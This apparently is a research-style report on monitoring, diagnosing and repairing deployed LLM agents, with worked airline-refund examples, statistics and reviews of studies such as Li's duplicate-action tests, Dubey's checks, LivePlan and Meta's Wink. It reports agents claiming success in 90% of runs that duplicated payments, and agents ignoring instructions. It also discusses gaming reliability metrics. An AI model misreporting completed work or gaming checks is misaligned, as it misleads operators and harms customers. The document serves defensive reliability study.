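Anthropic has not published how much worse the misrouted answers were. Suppose success on them fell from 90% to 60%. If 0.8% of requests were affected, overall success would fall by 0.24 percentage points. Detecting that drop with 80% power would take about 248,000 runs from before the fault and as many from after it. If 16% were affected, overall success would fall by 4.8 points, and about 740 runs from each period would be enough.

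Comparing misrouted requests with the others would take only about 30 of each, because the two groups differ by the full 30 points. Even if only 0.8% of requests were misrouted, fewer than 4,000 requests would include 30 misrouted ones. Splitting the results by server type could therefore have revealed the fault much earlier, but only if somebody had recorded which type handled each request.

A rare fault can affect many people. If each message has an independent 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, a user who sends 45 messages has a 30% chance of encountering the fault at least once. Sticky routing concentrates the bad answers on fewer users, so some get many while their colleagues get none. The two groups then give contradictory reports, as they did in 2025.

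### Which metrics could have caught the faults

Anthropic has not reported how the usual metrics of consistency, confidence and drift would have performed on these faults. The table is an analysis based on how each fault worked:

| Fault or change | Likely to reveal it | Likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers | Success rates split by server | A nightly test of 100 tasks |
| Out-of-place characters | A count of unexpected characters | Confidence based on token probabilities |
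| Disappearing tokens | Many repeated runs at different batch sizes | One run of each test task |
| Lower reasoning effort | A fixed test set, length of reasoning | Agreement between runs |
| Cleared reasoning | Repeated tool calls, cost per session | Test tasks without a long pause |
| Instruction to be brief | A large test set, run with and without the instruction | A small test set |

Tests for changed inputs would probably have missed all six, because none depended on a change in users' requests. The memory bug did remove the model's earlier reasoning from its input, but monitoring users' messages would not have revealed this.

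If test requests were routed the same way as customers' requests, a nightly test of 100 tasks would have had an average of less than one task sent to the wrong server in early August and 16 at the peak.

Checking whether repeated runs agreed might have protected some users from the disappearing tokens, because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. This check would have been less useful against misrouting if all the runs went to the same wrong server. Token probabilities could have been misleading for the out-of-place characters, because that fault gave nonsensical tokens a high probability. A confidence score calculated from those probabilities might therefore have been high for a corrupted answer.

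An agent with lower reasoning effort may fail the same extra tasks every time, so its results would still be consistent across runs. Anthropic's evaluations detected a small loss from lowering reasoning effort, but the company misjudged how much that loss would matter to users.

The memory bug would never appear in a benchmark task that runs without an hour's break. Live records of tool calls and costs were more likely to reveal it, and Laurenzo's audit confirms that tool calls had changed. But lower reasoning effort could also make an agent edit before it has read enough. Comparing sessions that had been idle for an hour with sessions that hadn't would have helped separate the effects of the bug from those of lower reasoning effort.

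Most tests would miss the 3% loss caused by the instruction to be brief, because detecting a decline that small can take well over a thousand runs before the change and as many after it.

### What privacy rules hide

In 2025 Anthropic's privacy controls limited how and when its engineers could read conversations, particularly those that users had not submitted as feedback. The controls protected users but also kept engineers from examining many of the exchanges they needed to reproduce the bugs. Submitted reports are also a biased sample, because people are more likely to report an answer when they are unhappy with it.

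Some checks don't require anyone to read a conversation. Software could count how many answers to English questions contain Thai characters and report only the total for each server. This would have worked well for the corrupted output, but someone has to define the count in advance, and that is much harder when the problem is an agent forgetting why it made an edit.

### When users or suppliers change

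*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes an investigation by OpenAI's Codex team into complaints about its coding agent. The complaints began around the launch of a new model in September 2025, but the company's main product metrics had shown no immediate sign of a problem. The team found no single large fault that would explain a steady decline. The account also covers changes in how people used Codex.

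It did find that a growing share of sessions used compaction, in which the model summarises a conversation that has nearly filled the context window and continues from the summary. The team's evaluations confirmed that performance fell as the number of compactions in a session rose. Users had also connected more external tools to Codex, and the team recommends simpler setups based on its evaluations. Turns and tokens per session had stayed fairly steady, so a monitor that tracked only session length would have missed both changes.

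OpenAI had itself introduced compaction, and its implementation needed improvement, so the case is not purely one of changing inputs. The team also found slightly worse performance on some older hardware and a bug, affecting fewer than 0.25% of sessions, that made the model switch languages mid-answer. Tibo does not report how much each cause contributed. The account is good evidence that changes in use can make an agent perform worse, but not of how much they did here.

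Lyft's agent succeeded about 90% of the time with simulated riders but did poorly after launch. *Production is the New Prototype* (DeVries, 2026) summarises a conference talk about it by a member of the ride-hailing company's team. The simulated riders were patient and gave plenty of detail, while real riders were impatient and answered in one or two words. The team then trained a model on real riders' messages to simulate users, and the gap between test and live results narrowed. The summary gives no live success rate, so the size of the gap is unknown.

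An agent can also break when its supplier releases a better model. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that prompts, scaffolds and tests become tied to the behaviour of a particular model. One team interviewed for the paper kept older models running alongside newer ones because an upgrade could break its agent's workflow.

### What practitioners told NIST

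The difficulties at Anthropic and OpenAI resemble those that practitioners had already described to NIST. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST publication also known as AI 800-4, draw on three workshops held in April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers. The workshops had 33, 26 and 157 attendees from government, companies, universities and civil society. Two reviewers sorted the attendees' remarks by theme, and the researchers arrived at six categories of monitoring:

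| Category | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended |
| Operational | Whether its infrastructure provides consistent service |
| Human factors | How people interact with it, and the quality of its output |
| Security | Whether it is vulnerable to attack or misuse |
| Compliance | Whether it follows laws, standards and guidelines |
| Large-scale impacts | Its wider effects on people |

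In Anthropic's 2025 incident, the misconfigured servers kept responding, so ordinary availability checks could pass while the answers got worse.

Attendees asked how to detect when a model "becomes stale", and whether anyone had measured its normal performance. They wanted agreed limits beyond which a change would trigger a review. One said it was unclear what to do once a monitor had found an anomaly. Attendees also had trouble collecting logs from systems spread over many machines.

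Operators also often lacked correct answers to compare with an agent's output. Rao and colleagues cite research which found that, after deployment, such answers often arrive late, cost a lot or never become available. Some declines emerge only over a long period, so operators need to keep records for longer. However, more detailed records can expose more about users. Even without a name, the times and details of an agent's activities might identify the person it was working for.

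The publication documents opinions and doesn't measure how common each problem is. NIST didn't record the workshops, and the quotations come from notes. But the attendees described these problems months before Anthropic's first postmortem, so they weren't reacting to it.

### What teams monitor

Research on monitoring has not filled these gaps. For *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues reviewed 94 sources in November, 57 of them from outside the academic literature. They divided a deployed system into five layers: data preparation, the model's predictions, the agent's steps and tools, the servers, and the application with its business results. No source covered all five layers, and only eight covered four.

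The servers, where Anthropic's 2025 faults arose, received the least attention. Only two sources monitored concept drift, such as a change in an airline's refund rules. All the material on whether agents complete their tasks came from outside the academic literature, much of it from companies that sell monitoring tools.

Of the 78 sources that presented a method or tool, 45 reported no formal evaluation, 24 reported offline or controlled tests, and nine reported an evaluation in live use. Many of the 45 are product websites, and companies may publish their tests elsewhere. Still, buyers have little public evidence on whether these products would catch a real decline in an agent's performance.

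Surveys suggest that teams more often record what their agents do than check whether it is right. LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* received 1,340 responses in late 2025. Among respondents with agents in live use:

| Practice | Share |
|---|---|
| Some means of observing the agent's behaviour | 94% |
| Full records of individual steps and tool calls | 71.5% |
| Evaluation of live results | 44.8% |
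| No evaluation at all | 22.8% |

In LangChain's survey, 94% of respondents can observe their agents and 22.8% never evaluate them, so at least 16.8% can observe their agents but never evaluate them. LangChain sells monitoring tools, and people who answer its survey are probably more interested in monitoring than most, so true adoption rates may be lower.

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed developers and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Among the agents in live or pilot use, 74% relied on people to check results, 52% used a language model as a judge, and 42% used fixed rules. These figures come from only 31 respondents, so the 74% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark with expected answers and relied on methods such as user feedback, live monitoring and A/B tests.

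Coding agents are easier to check than most, because software can compile their code and run tests on it. A mistake by an agent that handles insurance approvals may go unnoticed until somebody loses money or a patient's treatment is delayed.

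## Turning measurements into more resilient agents

Detecting a decline helps users only if somebody then repairs the agent. Engineers in other industries treat this work as a loop: they detect a failure, locate its cause, limit the harm, fix the fault, add the failure to their tests and measure again. Pan, Hong and Xie recommend the same loop for AI systems.

### From signal to repair

Suppose the flight-status tool starts returning old records, and the refund agent wrongly refuses 20 more passengers a day. The airline notices that refusals and complaints are rising, but the nightly test score hasn't changed. Staff therefore examine the live tools and find flights that the status tool lists as on schedule even though the booking system holds a cancellation notice. To limit the harm, they take over every refusal that depends on a flight's status and reopen recent ones. For a lasting fix,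 they make the tool report each record's age and have the scaffold reject records older than five minutes. They then add a case with an hour-old record to the nightly tests, run it several times, and check whether live refusals return to their previous level.

Other signals call for other remedies. Pan, Hong and Xie match failures to signals and controls in a long table, and a shorter one for the refund agent might look like this:

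| Signal | Check first | Limit the harm | Lasting repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| More tool errors | The tool's status | Retry, use another source or refer | Repair the tool |
| The same call many times in a row | Whether the results ever change | Stop the run | Clearer error messages, a limit on calls |
| Runs disagree | Whether the request is ambiguous | Ask the passenger or refer | Clearer rules, more test cases |
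| Confident errors | Recent cases with known answers | Refer more cases | Recalibrate the score |
| Nightly test score falls | Recent changes to the model, prompts or settings | Return to the old version | Correct the change and retest |
| More refusals, steady test score | Live tools and the mix of requests | Have staff check refusals | Repair the data or extend the tests |

The response should also become stronger as the risk grows. Pan, Hong and Xie suggest responses ranging from extra logging to pausing the run, asking a person to confirm, blocking the action and isolating the system. Complaints should feed into the loop too, and *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) recommends linking each one to the agent's trajectory and ranking them by frequency and business impact.

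Measuring again after a change is hard because failures tend to cluster. Pan, Hong and Xie found this in reports of self-driving cars leaving autonomous mode during road tests. Waymo's rate per mile fell by an estimated 2.1% a month, with a standard error of 1.1 points if the events were independent. But the monthly counts had about twice the variance that independent events would, which raises the standard error to 1.6 points and makes the decline statistically indistinguishable from zero. A single outage that causes 20 wrong refusals in an hour would distort the airline's before-and-after comparison in the same way.

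### What retries can and can't do

Retrying is the cheapest remedy for a failed tool call. If each attempt fails independently with probability q, and the agent makes up to m attempts at each of n required calls, then

chance that every call succeeds = (1 − q^m)^n

If each call fails with probability 0.2 and a task requires 20 calls, an agent that never retries gets through all of them only 1% of the time. Allowing up to three attempts per call raises the success rate to 85%, and allowing four raises it to 97%. With a limit of three, the agent makes an average of only 1.24 attempts per call.

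The formula assumes that a second attempt has a fresh chance of success. Suppose instead that one call in 100 hits a fault that lasts for the rest of the run. With 20 calls per run, 18% of runs will have at least one such fault, so success can't exceed 82% however often the agent retries. Silent errors limit success in a similar way, because the agent sees no error and has no reason to try again. Even if it retried, an outdated record would probably still be outdated.

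In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) found that retries didn't help when the tool was broken, because they returned the same bad result. A limit on repeated actions ended looping runs after 10 steps instead of 30, which saved time and money but didn't complete the task.

### Protecting payments from double execution

A retry can also do harm. If the refund tool times out, the agent can't tell whether the payment failed or only the confirmation did, so trying again may issue the refund twice.

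*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models on simulated services for billing, email, ticketing and similar work, over 25,930 runs. Software injected faults and kept a hidden ledger of every action that took effect. When an action took effect but its confirmation did not arrive, the six strongest models repeated it in only 0.5% of runs, because they checked before trying again. When the first request was still on its way and arrived 90 seconds later, they duplicated the action in 56% of runs. When the network delivered one request twice, the action was duplicated in 74% of runs. These rates apply only to runs with the fault, so they don't measure how often double payments happen in practice. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

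Checking before resending can't prevent duplicates when the original request arrives late. Suppose an agent always resends a lost payment within ten minutes. If the original is only delayed and arrives after 15 minutes, the agent can't distinguish it from a lost payment before resending, so the passenger gets paid twice. Waiting longer helps only if the delay has a known limit. In Li's tests, where delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour before checking still left duplicates in 16% of runs.

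The better protection is an idempotency key, a label the agent attaches to a request so that the service carries out that request at most once. When Li's services accepted keys for every action, agents used them in 98% of runs with a fault, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. All the remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or created a new key for the retry.

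The scaffold should therefore create the key once and reuse it. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes computing the key from the agent, the action, its contents and a time period. If the software recomputed the key after that period ended, the retry would look like a new payment. The airline could avoid the problem by designing its tool to refund each payment only once, as Li's simulated billing service did.

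Without this protection, automatic retries can be worse than no retries. When ordinary client software retried failed requests up to three times without telling the agent, the share of runs that performed every action exactly once fell from 72% to 50%.

### Fallbacks and checks of the final state

If retries fail, the agent needs another source or a person. The refund agent could look for a cancellation notice when the status tool is down. If each source is unavailable 2% of the time and their failures are independent, both will be down 0.04% of the time. But if half of each source's outages come from a database they share, both will be down about 1% of the time, so the second source helps much less.

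A check of the final state can catch errors that the tools did not report. Before the refund agent replies, its scaffold could confirm that the booking is cancelled, that the payment record shows one refund of the right amount, and that the agent looked up the flight's status. Dubey tested checks of this kind, which recomputed the agent's stated total from its tool results and confirmed that it had made every required call. They caught 96% of failures and raised no false alarm in 63 correct runs. A statistical monitor that looked for unusual behaviour caught 54% and raised a false alarm in 11 of the 63.

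The monitor also depended heavily on the model it had learned from. When it was moved from one small open-weight model to another, its AUROC was 0.53, little better than guessing, but recalibration on the second model raised this to 0.89. The checks needed no recalibration, but they would confirm a refusal based on an outdated flight record because they rely on the same tool results as the agent. Dubey acknowledges that only an outside source can expose a plausible wrong value.

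When a check fails, the scaffold can return the agent to an earlier step to try again. Dubey tested this on 55 failed runs. Rerunning the agent from that step recovered 16% of them, and also telling it which check had failed recovered 45%. Adding details of the error, which often included the correct total, recovered 36%, no better than naming the check alone. Naming the failed check raised overall success from 52% to 73% without making any correct run fail. These were small models on simple research tasks, so stronger agents may gain less.

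Rolling an agent back to an earlier point is safe only if it hasn't changed anything outside the conversation. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three cases. If the agent has only read data and the cause of the problem was temporary, a rollback is enough. If the cause is still there, such as a bad document that the agent will read again, the agent also needs a warning about it. If the agent has made any outside changes, the system refers the case to a person, because a rollback would erase the agent's memory of a payment, for example, without recovering the money.

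### Referring cases to a person

Referral limits the harm from faults that no automatic remedy can fix, but it takes staff time. Suppose the airline's agent gets 100 of its 1,000 daily requests wrong. A monitor with the accuracy of Dubey's would flag 54 of the errors and about 157 correct decisions, so three-quarters of the referrals would be unnecessary. The checks raised no false alarms in 127 correct runs across two sets of tests, but that result is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to 2.3%, or about 21 unnecessary referrals a day.

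The airline could also refer large refunds whatever the monitor finds. If e is the chance that a decision is wrong, d the share of errors that a reviewer catches and r the cost of a review, referral is worthwhile when a wrong payment would cost more than

threshold = r / (e × d)

If a review costs €5, 2% of decisions are wrong and reviewers catch 80% of errors, the review threshold is about €310. If 150 of the day's requests are above that amount and each review takes six minutes, the airline needs 15 hours of staff time a day. Rushed reviewers probably catch fewer errors, and if they caught only 50%, the threshold would rise to €500. Halving the agent's error rate would double the threshold, so fewer requests would need review.

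Many agents already run with frequent human involvement. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed agents in production and found that 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened.

### Training agents in noisy environments

Training can reduce an agent's weaknesses, whereas the remedies so far work around them. In *Learning to Act under Noise* (May 2026), Chen, Cai and colleagues described a method called NoisyAgent. They trained two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat what it did in successful runs.

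The agent attempted each task many times in parallel, at first without noise. The researchers then added noise to a growing share of the runs, up to half. Simulated users became vague, contradictory or repetitive, and tools returned errors, truncated records, misleading values or irrelevant detail. The noise became harder whenever the success rate in noisy runs came within five percentage points of the rate in clean ones.

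The training signal for each run is its advantage, which compares the run with others of the same task:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

NoisyAgent computes advantages separately for clean and noisy runs. Suppose six of eight clean runs and two of eight noisy runs succeed. If all 16 runs were in a single group, every success would have an advantage of 1. In separate groups, a clean success has an advantage of 0.58 and a noisy success has an advantage of 1.73, so the model learns more from succeeding under difficult conditions.

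The researchers compared NoisyAgent with three standard training methods that used only clean runs. These are average success rates over six kinds of task, in per cent, with GSPO as the clean method because NoisyAgent builds on it:

| Model | Training | With noise | Without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 14.9 | 19.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Clean | 22.1 | 28.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | NoisyAgent | 25.9 | 29.9 |
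| Qwen3-32B | None | 21.5 | 28.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | Clean | 27.5 | 35.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | NoisyAgent | 32.1 | 37.7 |

Training without noise made both models more capable but hardly more robust. They kept 75% to 77% of their success under noise both before and after that training, compared with about 86% with NoisyAgent. On delivery tasks, adding noise to every training run worked less well than adding none, with success rates under noise of 13.3% and 16.0%. The full NoisyAgent method, which introduces noise differently, reached 21.5%.

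Training each model took three to five days, on 32 high-end GPUs for the smaller model and 64 for the larger. An airline that rents its model from another company usually can't train it this way, though the supplier could.

It is unclear whether the gains carry over to unfamiliar noise. The researchers tested the models on *AgentNoiseBench*, which covers the same six areas of work as the training, such as airline service and food delivery, and nearly the same kinds of noise. The models also improved slightly without noise, which suggests they learned something more general. A stronger test would be to leave one kind of noise, such as misleading values, out of the training and check whether the training still improved the agent's handling of it.

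### Steering a coding agent during a run

An operator who can't retrain the model can still correct it while it works. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, August 2026) presents LivePlan, a system added to an existing scaffold for fixing software bugs. Before each action, fixed rules check the trajectory for ten kinds of problem. If the agent is about to submit a fix without testing it, or keeps repeating a cycle of actions, LivePlan blocks the action and gives advice. For a milder problem, such as spending seven steps in a row searching the code, it lets the action proceed and gives advice afterwards. A second, stronger model writes the advice at most once every five steps, and LivePlan uses standard messages in between.

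The researchers compared LivePlan with the unmodified agent, with a method called SAGE that writes a new plan after a complete run and starts again, and with a version in which the second model gave advice every five steps without any rules. The figures are success rates on the Python tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, in per cent:

| Agent's model | Unmodified | SAGE | Advice every five steps | LivePlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
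| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.8 | 18.8 | 28.8 | 34.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.2 | 18.2 | 26.1 | 28.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.5 | 50.4 | 54.5 | 58.0 |

Much of LivePlan's gain comes from the help of a stronger model. The version with regular advice had the same help, so the rules added two to five points, or roughly 6 to 14 tasks per model. Regular advice also caused each agent to fail 11 to 17 tasks that it had solved unaided, compared with two to seven for LivePlan. The average extra cost was $0.08 per task.

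To check whether luck explained the gains, the researchers reran the unmodified agents and kept only the tasks with the same outcome both times. On those tasks, LivePlan's gains fell from 12.3, 15.2 and 5.5 points to 7.2, 9.9 and 3.4. The researchers call these margins comparable, though they are more than a third smaller. Some shrinkage is to be expected, because they removed borderline tasks, where good advice is most likely to change the outcome.

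Liu and colleagues tested LivePlan only on coding, and several of its rules assume the stages of a bug fix: finding the fault, reproducing it, editing the code and testing the result. The rules against repeated actions should work for a refund agent, but the airline would have to replace the others with its own. The three models the agents used are also well behind the current leaders, and the strongest gained the least from LivePlan.

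### Deciding when an agent is ready

Any repair can introduce a new fault, so the changed agent needs to pass its tests again before release. A single run of each task isn't enough. Gupta argues that what matters is how many bookings would succeed in 1,000 attempts with varied wording and occasional tool failures. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that companies set minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a pilot to full use. They keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide a rare disaster. On τ-bench, wrong charges and refunds were the most common safety violation for every model, so the airline should set a separate limit for them.

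The evidence required grows quickly with the standard. To show with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds at least a share R of the time, the number of successes in a row that it needs is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(R)

Showing with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds at least 99% of the time takes 299 test cases without a failure. Showing 99.9% takes about 3,000, and 99.999% takes about 300,000. The cases also have to be a fair sample of real requests. Running 30 requests ten times each gives 300 results, but if the agent always succeeds or always fails on the same request, the repeat runs add no information and the sample is effectively 30 cases.

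A pilot in which staff approve every decision can supply this evidence with little extra work, since it produces 1,000 checked decisions a day. The airline might let the agent pay small refunds without review after 299 correct decisions in a row, and larger ones after 3,000 in a row. Rabanser and colleagues agree that requirements should become stricter as an agent gains autonomy.

Gradual rollout then limits the damage from whatever the tests missed. Suppose a new version's success rate is 70% instead of 90%, and the airline gives it 5% of requests, or 50 a day. To detect the fall, staff would need to check about 60 of its decisions and 60 from the old version, which takes just over a day. By then the new version would have made about 12 extra mistakes, compared with 200 a day after a full release. A fall to 87% would take about 35 days to detect. Small trials therefore detect large faults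 well but small or partial ones poorly, as Anthropic's experience in 2025 shows.

The airline should also keep the old version ready so that it can switch back, because newer models aren't better in every respect. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues at Meta, 2026) found that coding agents ignored instructions less often with Claude Opus 4.5 than with Claude Sonnet 4.5 (13.2% of runs compared with 18.7%), but got stuck in loops more often (3.6% compared with 2.2%). Switching back restores the software but doesn't reverse payments, so the airline still has to review the new version's decisions.

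### Will teams optimise the score instead of the agent?

Once a release depends on a score, teams have a reason to raise it even in ways that don't improve the agent. An agent that refuses every refund, even valid ones, has perfect outcome consistency. A lower temperature can make runs agree more without making them more accurate, and training on a published set of rewordings can raise the wording ratio without improving performance on new rewordings. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics can be gamed, creating a false sense of security, and that companies could use good scores to justify releasing an agent too early.

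Their main reply is to keep changing the tests. Testers would replace the fixed list of tasks with a program that renames fields, reorders responses, introduces new versions of tools and injects faults at chosen rates. They would also rerun the agent at regular intervals. A company can go further by hiding some kinds of change from the people who build the agent. If the agent keeps 99% of its accuracy on familiar rewordings and 85% on hidden ones, the gap is a sign that the team has tuned it to the test.

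Hidden tests become less reliable the more a team uses them to choose between versions, even if nobody cheats. Suppose a team tries 20 versions that all have a true success rate of 90%, tests each on a different set of 100 tasks and releases the best. The winner will score about 95% on average, purely by luck. The team should test the winner again on fresh tasks before trusting its score. For the same reason, the failures that staff add to the nightly tests should stay separate from the hidden set. They help show that an old fault hasn't returned, but after a while every version will pass them.

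Reliability metrics can still be gamed, but accuracy scores are just as easy to game, so abandoning reliability metrics wouldn't solve the problem. Reporting accuracy, consistency and robustness together makes the crudest tricks easy to spot.

### Evidence from live systems

Li, Dubey, Chen and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues all tested their remedies on benchmarks or simulated services, so their results show only that a remedy can work under those conditions. Very few studies have measured whether operators who monitor a live agent and act on what they find end up with fewer failures.

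The best evidence comes from *Wink*, a system that Meta built for its own coding agents. A language model periodically reads the agent's trajectory and looks for loops, repeated tool failures and departures from the user's instructions. If it finds a problem, it adds advice to the agent's conversation. Nanda and colleagues split live traffic evenly between sessions with and without Wink for 15 days. Sessions with Wink had significantly fewer failed tool calls, tokens and interventions by engineers. These outcomes matter to users, but they don't establish that the finished code was correct more often.

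Wink's other headline figure is weaker evidence. Agents recovered in 91% of the 5,194 runs that needed one intervention, according to a language model that read the next 15 steps. The researchers checked some of these judgments by hand and confirmed about 86% of the recoveries they checked. More importantly, they give no recovery rate for similar runs without advice. Some agents would have recovered anyway, as 16% of Dubey's did when they simply tried again.

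Other deployment studies measure narrower outcomes. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a procedure that revised written instructions using old support tickets. The procedure's evaluation measured how well the answers matched experts' responses, not whether the live system became safer. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a project that put a failure detector into a working agent system. The project set rules in advance for analysing the results and for switching the detector from silent observation to active use, which makes it harder to choose a favourable measure afterwards.

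The airline could run its own trial by switching on a monitor for a random half of its requests and having staff check a sample from each half. If the monitor cut the rate of wrong decisions from 10% to 7%, staff would need to check about 1,350 decisions in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. At 50 checks a day across both halves, that would take nearly eight weeks.
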